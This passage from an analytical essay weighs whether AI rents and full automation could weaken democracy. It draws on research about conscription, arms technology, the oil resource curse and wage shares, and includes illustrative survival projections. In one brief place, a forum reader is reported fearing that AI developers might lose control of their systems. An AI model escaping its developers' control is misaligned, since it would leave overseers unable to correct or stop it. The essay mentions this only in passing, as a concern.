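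In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the rich share power only when the foreign threat is moderate. They concede nothing if it is slight. If it is grave, the rich would lose so much in a defeat that soldiers can trust them to pay what they promise, so the rich can keep all the power. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why imperial Germany built a welfare state without becoming a democracy. Their dates for universal suffrage cluster around the world wars: 1918 in Austria and Sweden, 1919 in Germany and the Netherlands, and 1946 in France and Italy. But Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War, so the timing is only suggestive.

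*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test. It covers countries in which some men still lacked the vote, with 1,371 yearly observations and 47 extensions of the vote to more men. Without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5% a year in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Over a four-year war, these rates imply a chance of about 40% with conscription and 6% without. Conscription did not make countries more likely to extend the vote to women alone, which is what one would expect if the vote was a reward for fighting.

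The same study gives much less support to the fear that automated armies would destroy democracy. Conscription did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, even just after a war, when armed men were coming home. It also did not protect democracies from collapse or coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century and suffered repeated coups, and conscripts helped carry out Chile's 1973 coup.

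The decline of mass armies also provides a partial test. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first made it possible to supply millions of men, and shrank after 1970, as precision weapons made such numbers less useful. Dozens of dictatorships became democracies over the next 30 years, whereas democracy should have retreated if rulers had tolerated elections only because they needed mass armies. Britain had stopped calling up conscripts by the end of 1960 and the United States did so in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted.

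That experiment was only a partial test, because both governments still needed workers, taxpayers and a professional army. But it suggests that people can keep a right long after the reason for granting it has gone.

### Rulers who need fewer soldiers

The evidence on using force against citizens is more worrying than the evidence on fighting foreign armies. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traces the spread of 29 military technologies, from muskets to jets, in all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. Modern weapons spread from western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, so many dictators acquired them while their subjects were still poor and badly organised.

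*The Perils of Modern Arms* reports that resistance to a dictatorship made democracy more likely only where weapons were not more advanced than the economy. Among autocracies with similar incomes, those with better weapons than the median were half as likely to become democratic. In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) re-ran the analysis with different weights for the technologies, checked whether a few countries or periods drove the results, and found that the main findings largely held.

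This matters long before a state can do without soldiers. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and police, of whom 20,000 would fire on a crowd. If he needs 50,000 to hold the capital, he falls. If better weapons and surveillance reduce the number he needs to 10,000, he survives, although four-fifths of his forces would refuse the order. Weapons already save labour. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, note that states with more advanced arms have fewer military personnel for the same spending. The data now include armed drones.

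Militaries are investing in weapons that choose targets without a human because enemies can jam drones and attack their pilots, UnHerd reports. But a weapon that destroys tanks cannot patrol a city or search a house, so governments will need people for such work for some time.

Smaller forces also bring a danger for the ruler. If he depends on 10,000 loyal men instead of 50,000, each of them can demand more, and a coup needs fewer conspirators. If he depends on machines, he has to trust the people who maintain and can reprogram them. Automation could therefore free a ruler from the public but leave him dependent on a few officers or engineers. That would do ordinary citizens little good unless those few people sided with them. Having weapons also doesn't guarantee that a ruler will keep power. The communist governments of eastern Europe had plenty of tanks in 1989, and most of them fell without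 using them.

### An argument that does not need oil

Ben Garfinkel's 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* reaches a conclusion close to Drago and Laine's without using the resource curse. It starts with the history of states, which have existed for about 5,000 years and were normally dictatorships for nearly all of that time. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries, and other trends of that length have reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

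Garfinkel then borrows an explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which industrialisation gave the rich less reason to fear democracy and made it riskier for them to refuse it. In a farming society the rich own land, which voters could easily divide among the poor. A car factory is much harder to divide without ruining it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from schools that educate their workers, so they mind moderate taxes less. Meanwhile, crowds gather more easily in cities, mass armies put weapons in ordinary people's hands, and a strike or riot does more damage when factories depend on one another.

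Full automation would reverse most of this. Schools would no longer make owners richer. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and automated policing could make revolt much less frightening. With no wages, most people might live on welfare while a few lived on investments, so voters would have more reason to demand redistribution and the rich more reason to resist it. Garfinkel describes the present as a period between industrialisation and automation in which democracy happens to flourish.

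None of these steps would change if new data showed that oil had never harmed a democracy. The argument also does not depend on large AI rents, because people whose work had lost its value would have nothing to withhold, whoever received the gains from AI.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research on why democracies arose and reaches a similar conclusion. The review identifies three main causes: growing equality, governments' need for mass armies, and employers' need for educated workers. Automation could weaken all three. It could also remove advantages that have helped democracies outlast their rivals. Soviet planners, for example, could never process enough information to run an economy well from the centre, and AI might let their successors do it. The review gives little credit to the popular idea that armed citizens keep governments honest. Libya had 15.5 guns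 per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 still needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi.

Von Knebel's choice of causes partly determined the review's result. The review concentrates on causes that automation is likely to affect. It largely leaves out others that might preserve a democracy after its citizens lost their economic power, such as democratic neighbours and past experience of political pluralism.

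It also explains the Gulf monarchies by the fact that oil cannot move. People whose wealth is stuck in one place cannot escape taxes, so they have more to fear from voters. Von Knebel suggests that AI could be similar, but although a company cannot move a data centre, it can copy a model to another country in hours. On this theory, the owners of AI should be less afraid of democracy than the owners of oil are, because voters could take less from them.

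Both works face a deeper problem because factories, cities, schools, mass armies and votes spread together, largely in countries that traded with, fought and copied one another. Nobody can isolate which of these changes mattered. Garfinkel warns against trusting any of the theories too much, and von Knebel acknowledges small samples and possible confounding causes. One reader of Garfinkel's essay objected that it gave no statistics on how often trends of that length reverse, and Garfinkel welcomed the idea of a database that could supply them. Researchers on oil can at least compare dozens of countries that have oil with others that do not, whereas no country has automated its workforce. Leaving oil out of the argument avoids the dispute but also discards the best data on what happens when rulers need their citizens less.

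### Could people without leverage keep the vote?

Human work may keep more of its value than Garfinkel expects. Suppose a hospital needs ten kinds of work and AI does nine of them for almost nothing. The people who do the tenth can stop the whole hospital, and their pay may rise. If every industry keeps some task that only people can do, or that customers want a person to do, workers as a group could stay powerful. But only the people doing those tasks would have this leverage, and they might use it only to raise their own pay. Iran's oil workers used theirs to help overthrow the shah, but citizens couldn't count on other workers to do the same.

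Elections and courts may also bind rulers for reasons largely unrelated to people's economic value. A president who loses an election usually leaves because soldiers and officials expect one another to obey the winner, and an officer who backs the loser risks having no support. If AI systems did their work, the outcome would depend on whose orders the systems followed. Engineers could design them to follow a court's ruling on who had won, and they might do so more reliably than a frightened officer. This safeguard would fail if the president could order a change to the software beforehand.

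The most common counterexample is people who do not work. About four in ten Americans over 15 have no paid job. Retired people cannot strike and few could fight, but no serious politician proposes to take away their vote. Democracies have moved away from tying the vote to a person's usefulness. Until 1918, Britain denied the vote to most people who had recently received poor relief. The law that ended this rule also gave the vote to nearly all men.

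But pensioners still have workers as allies, so they cannot show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

The Pacific island of Nauru came closer to that situation. After independence in 1968, its government lived on phosphate, which mostly foreign workers dug. Nauruans paid no income tax and the country had no army, so the state didn't need its citizens' money or military service, and needed little of their labour. They kept electing a parliament, which voted presidents out more than once. But Nauru had only about 8,000 people in the 1980s and relied on Australia for its defence, so a president who wanted to ignore the voters had no troops to send against them.

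## How far should the oil evidence move a forecast about AI?

Even if researchers proved that oil makes dictatorships last longer, a forecaster would still have to decide how much of that finding applies to AI. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, call this a question of transportability, because it applies a result from one set of cases to another. They list six features that can differ between the two sets: the mechanism, the setting, the cause, the outcome, the kind of unit and the period. A finding may hold when one feature changes but fail when two change together. Moving from oil to AI changes both the cause and the period, and full automation would change the setting too.

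### What has to match

A finding applies most reliably to a new case when the same mechanism operates under similar conditions and the case falls within the range of values researchers have observed.

Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, treat mechanisms as central to applying evidence from one setting to another, because different settings can share a mechanism. If oil protects dictators by paying for police and patronage, AI profits should protect them too, provided the ruler can spend the money. Oil also helped a few Gulf sheikhdoms become states, but that role has no counterpart in AI.

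Andersen and Ross write that most meaningful claims in political science probably hold only under historical conditions that change over time. By that reasoning, if the oil curse depended on governments collecting the profits, it may not apply to AI profits that stay with shareholders.

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, by King and Zeng, uses a simple example to show the danger of predicting outside the observed range. If one more year of education raises income by $1,000, a straight-line model implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000. The model may fit the data very well, but nobody has 50 extra years of education. King and Zeng prove that the further a prediction lies from the data, the more it can differ between two models that fit the data equally well.

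Better studies of oil would remove only some of the error in a forecast about AI. Findley and colleagues distinguish several sources of error in an estimate. Some errors arise within the study, for instance because the countries with oil already differed from the others. The rest arise because the studied cases don't represent the ones of interest, or because researchers measured something other than what matters. Most of the dispute about oil since 2001 has concerned errors within the studies. Even a perfect experiment that gave oil to countries at random would leave the other errors in a forecast about AI.

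### A democracy with rents at half of GDP

The second model of Wiens and colleagues, which covers income from all resources, shows how much these conditions matter. The projection below uses their coefficients, but it is only an illustration, and they did not make it.

Take a democracy with a 99% chance of surviving each year. Leaving aside the possibility that it falls and recovers, it has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. Now let rents rise from nothing to half of GDP and stay there. The model gives

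chance of surviving a year = Λ(4.595 + β × R)

where 4.595 is the natural logarithm of odds of 99 to 1, R is the share of rents in GDP and β is the coefficient on resources. As before, Λ turns the result into a probability.

The forecast depends almost wholly on whether the coefficient for democracies or the one for autocracies applies. For democracies, β is −5.13 + 4.88, or −0.25. With R at 0.5, a democracy's yearly chance of survival falls from 99% to 98.9%, and its chance of lasting 50 years is about 57%. If the coefficient for autocracies, −5.13, applied to the democracy instead, those chances would be 88.4% and about 0.2%.

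The coefficient for autocracies may also be relevant to democracies, because a democracy might respond to rents more like an autocracy if full automation removed the leverage that makes rulers obey a constitution. The oil data cannot show whether it would.

The coefficient for democracies is also imprecise. If the estimates for autocracies and democracies are roughly independent, its standard error is about 1.4 (√(2.03² − 1.50²) = 1.37) and its 95% range is about −2.9 to +2.4. The table shows how this affects a democracy's chance of lasting 50 years, first with rents at Norway's level of resource income and then at half of GDP.

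| Coefficient | Rents at 7.3% of GDP | Rents at 50% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, central estimate (−0.25) | 60% | 57% |
| Democracies, optimistic end (+2.4) | 66% | 86% |
| Democracies, pessimistic end (−2.9) | 54% | 12% |
| Autocracies (−5.13) | 48% | 0.2% |

With rents at Norway's level, the choice of coefficient makes a modest difference. If rents reach half of GDP, the same estimate for democracies is compatible with both a 12% and an 86% chance of survival. A finding of "no detectable effect" is therefore not evidence that democracies would be safe with rents that high.

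Even the range from 12% to 86% is too narrow, because it depends on the model keeping the same form at any level of rents. Suppose instead that rents do almost no harm to a democracy below a fifth of GDP, because the government still needs its taxpayers, and that each dollar above that level does as much harm as it would in an autocracy. This model would fit Norway's history as well as the original does, but it gives a democracy with rents at half of GDP only a 9% chance of lasting 50 years.

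### What the projection leaves out

The coefficients describe correlations, so giving a democracy more rents might not change its prospects by the amount in the table.

No democracy in the data had resource income averaging anywhere near half of GDP. Wiens and colleagues' highest figure is 7.3%, for Norway. That looks too low as a maximum, because oil made up roughly a fifth of Venezuela's GDP during much of its four democratic decades, but even a fifth is far below half.

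Oil now accounts for more than half of Guyana's GDP and, according to Swenson and Schmoll, 92% of its exports. But the model measures what a country's resources sell for, and Guyana's government has so far received only a small part of that. In 2025, 75% of the oil revenue went to repaying ExxonMobil's development costs and the other 25% counted as profit, according to the International Trade Administration's *Guyana Country Commercial Guide*. The government's fund gets half of the profit and a 2% royalty, or about 14.5 cents of every dollar of oil revenue. Guyana's oil sales are as large as the rents in the projection, but most of the rent will come after 2027, once the companies have recovered their costs.

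Guyana's record so far is mixed. Swenson and Schmoll report that the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and that the president then won re-election with a larger majority in a less contentious vote than in 2020. But International IDEA's *Guyana* finds significant declines since 2019 in the credibility of elections and in freedom of expression.

The projection also holds GDP fixed, although AI would raise it. In the same model, higher income per head makes a democracy more likely to survive. The coefficient on log income for democracies is 0.37 + 0.80, or 1.17. If the rents came on top of the existing economy, GDP would double, which would add 1.17 × ln 2, or about 0.81, to the number inside Λ. A democracy's chance of lasting 50 years would then rise from 57% to 78% with the central estimate, from 12% to 38% at the pessimistic end, and from 0.2% to 6% with the coefficient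 for autocracies.

A forecaster should not count all of that gain. In most of the countries behind the estimate, higher income came with better-educated people in more specialised jobs. If those people are what protects a democracy, doubling GDP by replacing them would not protect it in the same way.

The starting risk matters as much as the coefficient. Judging by history, a 1% yearly chance of collapse is far too high for the United States. The political scientist Daniel Treisman estimated in an article for Good Authority that the American risk in 2016 was less than 1 in 3,000. By his count, no democracy had ever failed with income per head above $22,000, or after surviving for 65 years. If the projection starts from a yearly risk of 1 in 3,000, a democracy without rents has a 98% chance of lasting 50 years. With rents at half of GDP, the chance is still 81%, even using the coefficient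 for autocracies.

Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, still considered the risk of democratic collapse in the United States extremely low. That is good evidence against expecting a collapse next year, but much weaker evidence about an automated economy, because the estimate is based on the long survival of countries whose wealth came from their people's work. Low yearly risks can also be misleading. Treisman's model put the risk in Weimar Germany in 1932 at less than 3%, which was 78 times the American figure, and Hitler took power the next year.

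### What a believer, a sceptic and a conditionalist should conclude

People who disagree about oil can still agree about AI, because automation might harm democracy without any help from rents. For an economy with large AI rents and little need for human work, a simple way to combine the two dangers is

chance of harm = 1 − (1 − c × t) × (1 − a)

Here c is the chance that oil makes rulers less accountable, and t is the chance that, if it does, AI rents would do the same. The chance that automation alone would do comparable harm, by removing citizens' labour and coercive leverage, is a. The formula treats the danger from AI rents and the danger from automation as independent.

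In an invented example, a believer in the oil curse gives the finding a 90% chance of being true, and a sceptic gives it 20%. Both think there is a 30% chance that the finding, if true, carries over to AI, and a 20% chance that automation does the harm by itself. The believer's total risk is then 42% and the sceptic's is 25%. If both raise the chance that automation does the harm by itself to 50%, the totals become 64% and 53%. The narrower gap illustrates why someone who is already worried about automation has less to learn from the dispute about oil.

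The dangers are not fully independent, however. If oil rulers stopped needing taxpayers and became no less accountable, that would be some evidence against the idea that rulers listen only to people they need. A sceptic should therefore lower a as well, but only slightly, because oil rulers still needed soldiers and workers.

Someone who believes the oil evidence should revise forecasts about autocracies the most. Suppose an autocracy has a 2% chance of becoming democratic each year, or about 33% over 20 years. If rents rise by 10 percentage points of GDP, the yearly chance falls to 1.2% and the 20-year chance to about 22%, by Wiens and colleagues' estimate. This is within the range of their data, since many of the autocracies they studied had resource income at that level. The estimate could apply to China if its government collected AI rents that large, which would be far more than AI earns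 today.

The same believer has much less reason to predict that AI rents will bring down an established democracy. Andersen and Ross found that a large rise in oil income changed a country's Polity score by at most about one point, and only in the period when most of the money went to governments. By their account, a believer should wait to see who receives the AI profits before revising a forecast about the United States.

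A sceptic about the resource curse has no reason to raise a forecast of harm from AI because of oil, but AI could do harm even if oil did not. In the forum discussion of Drago and Laine's essays, the reader who rejected the standard story of the resource curse feared AI more than Drago and Laine seemed to. This reader argued that an AI able to run every company could also make biological or military weapons, and that its developers might lose control of it. Another reader thought disaster was more likely to come from a coup carried out with AI, or from AI propaganda and lobbying, than from people losing economic power. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks. A sceptic can accept that reply because it doesn't depend on oil.

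A conditionalist thinks that oil's effect depends on circumstances, so their forecast about AI depends on whether a country's institutions would keep working under automation. Suppose they give the democracy in the earlier example, with rents at half of GDP, a 10% chance of responding like an autocracy and a 90% chance of responding like the average democracy. Its chance of lasting 50 years is then about 51%. If the chance of responding like an autocracy is 50%, the figure falls to 29%. Evidence about institutions should therefore change this forecast more than another regression on oil would.

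Conditionalists also have to name their conditions in advance. If they call institutions strong or weak only after seeing whether democracy survived, they can explain any outcome without having forecast it.

### Where the government's money comes from

To judge whether a country is moving towards the conditions in the AI-rent argument, a forecaster could look at where public revenue comes from, what share of income goes to workers, and who controls the AI companies.

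The share of government revenue that comes from resources is the measure closest to the theory. Wiens and colleagues substituted oil's share of GDP, which has a correlation of 0.72 with that measure, so the two can diverge. A large AI industry that pays little tax gives a ruler little money, and Guyana shows that sales can far exceed public income. A rise in AI's share of government revenue should therefore move a forecast more than an equal rise in its share of GDP.

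What happens to other taxes also matters. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* warns that AI may gradually erode taxes on wages and human consumption, the two main sources of revenue in modern tax systems. A forecaster could estimate each year how much revenue a government would lose if most of its citizens stopped earning. The American federal government would now lose at least two-thirds. The estimate should leave out any tax that people pay from government payments.

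### Why a falling wage share can mislead

The workers' share of national income, or wage share, can fall while wages rise. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium (2026)* shows how, using a model in which firms can substitute AI for labour. If substitution is easy enough, more AI lowers the wage share, but substitution must be easier still before more AI lowers wages. In the paper's main example, which lies between these two thresholds, 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so the wage share falls by about 1%.

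*Resolving the automation paradox (2026)* goes further and estimates that the wage share in 12 industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages. If so, a technology that lowered the share would at first make workers better off. The paper assumes competitive markets and warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital.

The wage level is the better guide to citizens' living standards, but the wage share is more useful for judging their leverage, because it shows roughly how much of the tax base still depends on people. If wages rise while the share falls, citizens could become richer and lose influence at the same time, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A forecaster should also check how widely people own shares in AI companies and how many people could still cause disruption by going on strike, since the wage share measures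 neither.

### Who controls the AI companies

Whether AI profits strengthen a ruler depends on whether the ruler can direct the people who earn them. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire points out that a new source of wealth lets an autocrat promote new allies and weaken the established elite. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI firms that share Xi's priorities and disciplined entrepreneurs who are more independent. If the new AI elite owes its success to Xi, it could give him an alternative base of support, though Kaire says it is too early to know how far this has gone.

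This would matter even if AI brought the Chinese government little extra revenue, because a dictator has to worry about the party and the army as well as the public. In Kaire's theory, leaders who depend on a strong elite often repress the opposition to reassure it. A leader with a loyal AI elite might need less of this repression, but fewer powerful people would be able to refuse his orders or remove him.

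In a democracy, either the government or the AI companies could end up controlling the other. The oil evidence would offer little guidance if the companies wrote their own rules. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences (2026)* argues that AI's huge need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the companies they are supposed to supervise. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical tool against the political dangers of AI.

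The oil evidence would become much more relevant if a president or ruling party could choose the heads of AI companies, or spend their profits without the legislature's approval. Public ownership alone is a weaker sign of such control. A government may own shares without voting rights, and may control a private company through contracts, licences or the threat of prosecution. Forecasters should look at who can dismiss an AI company's chief executive and what happens to executives who fund the opposition.
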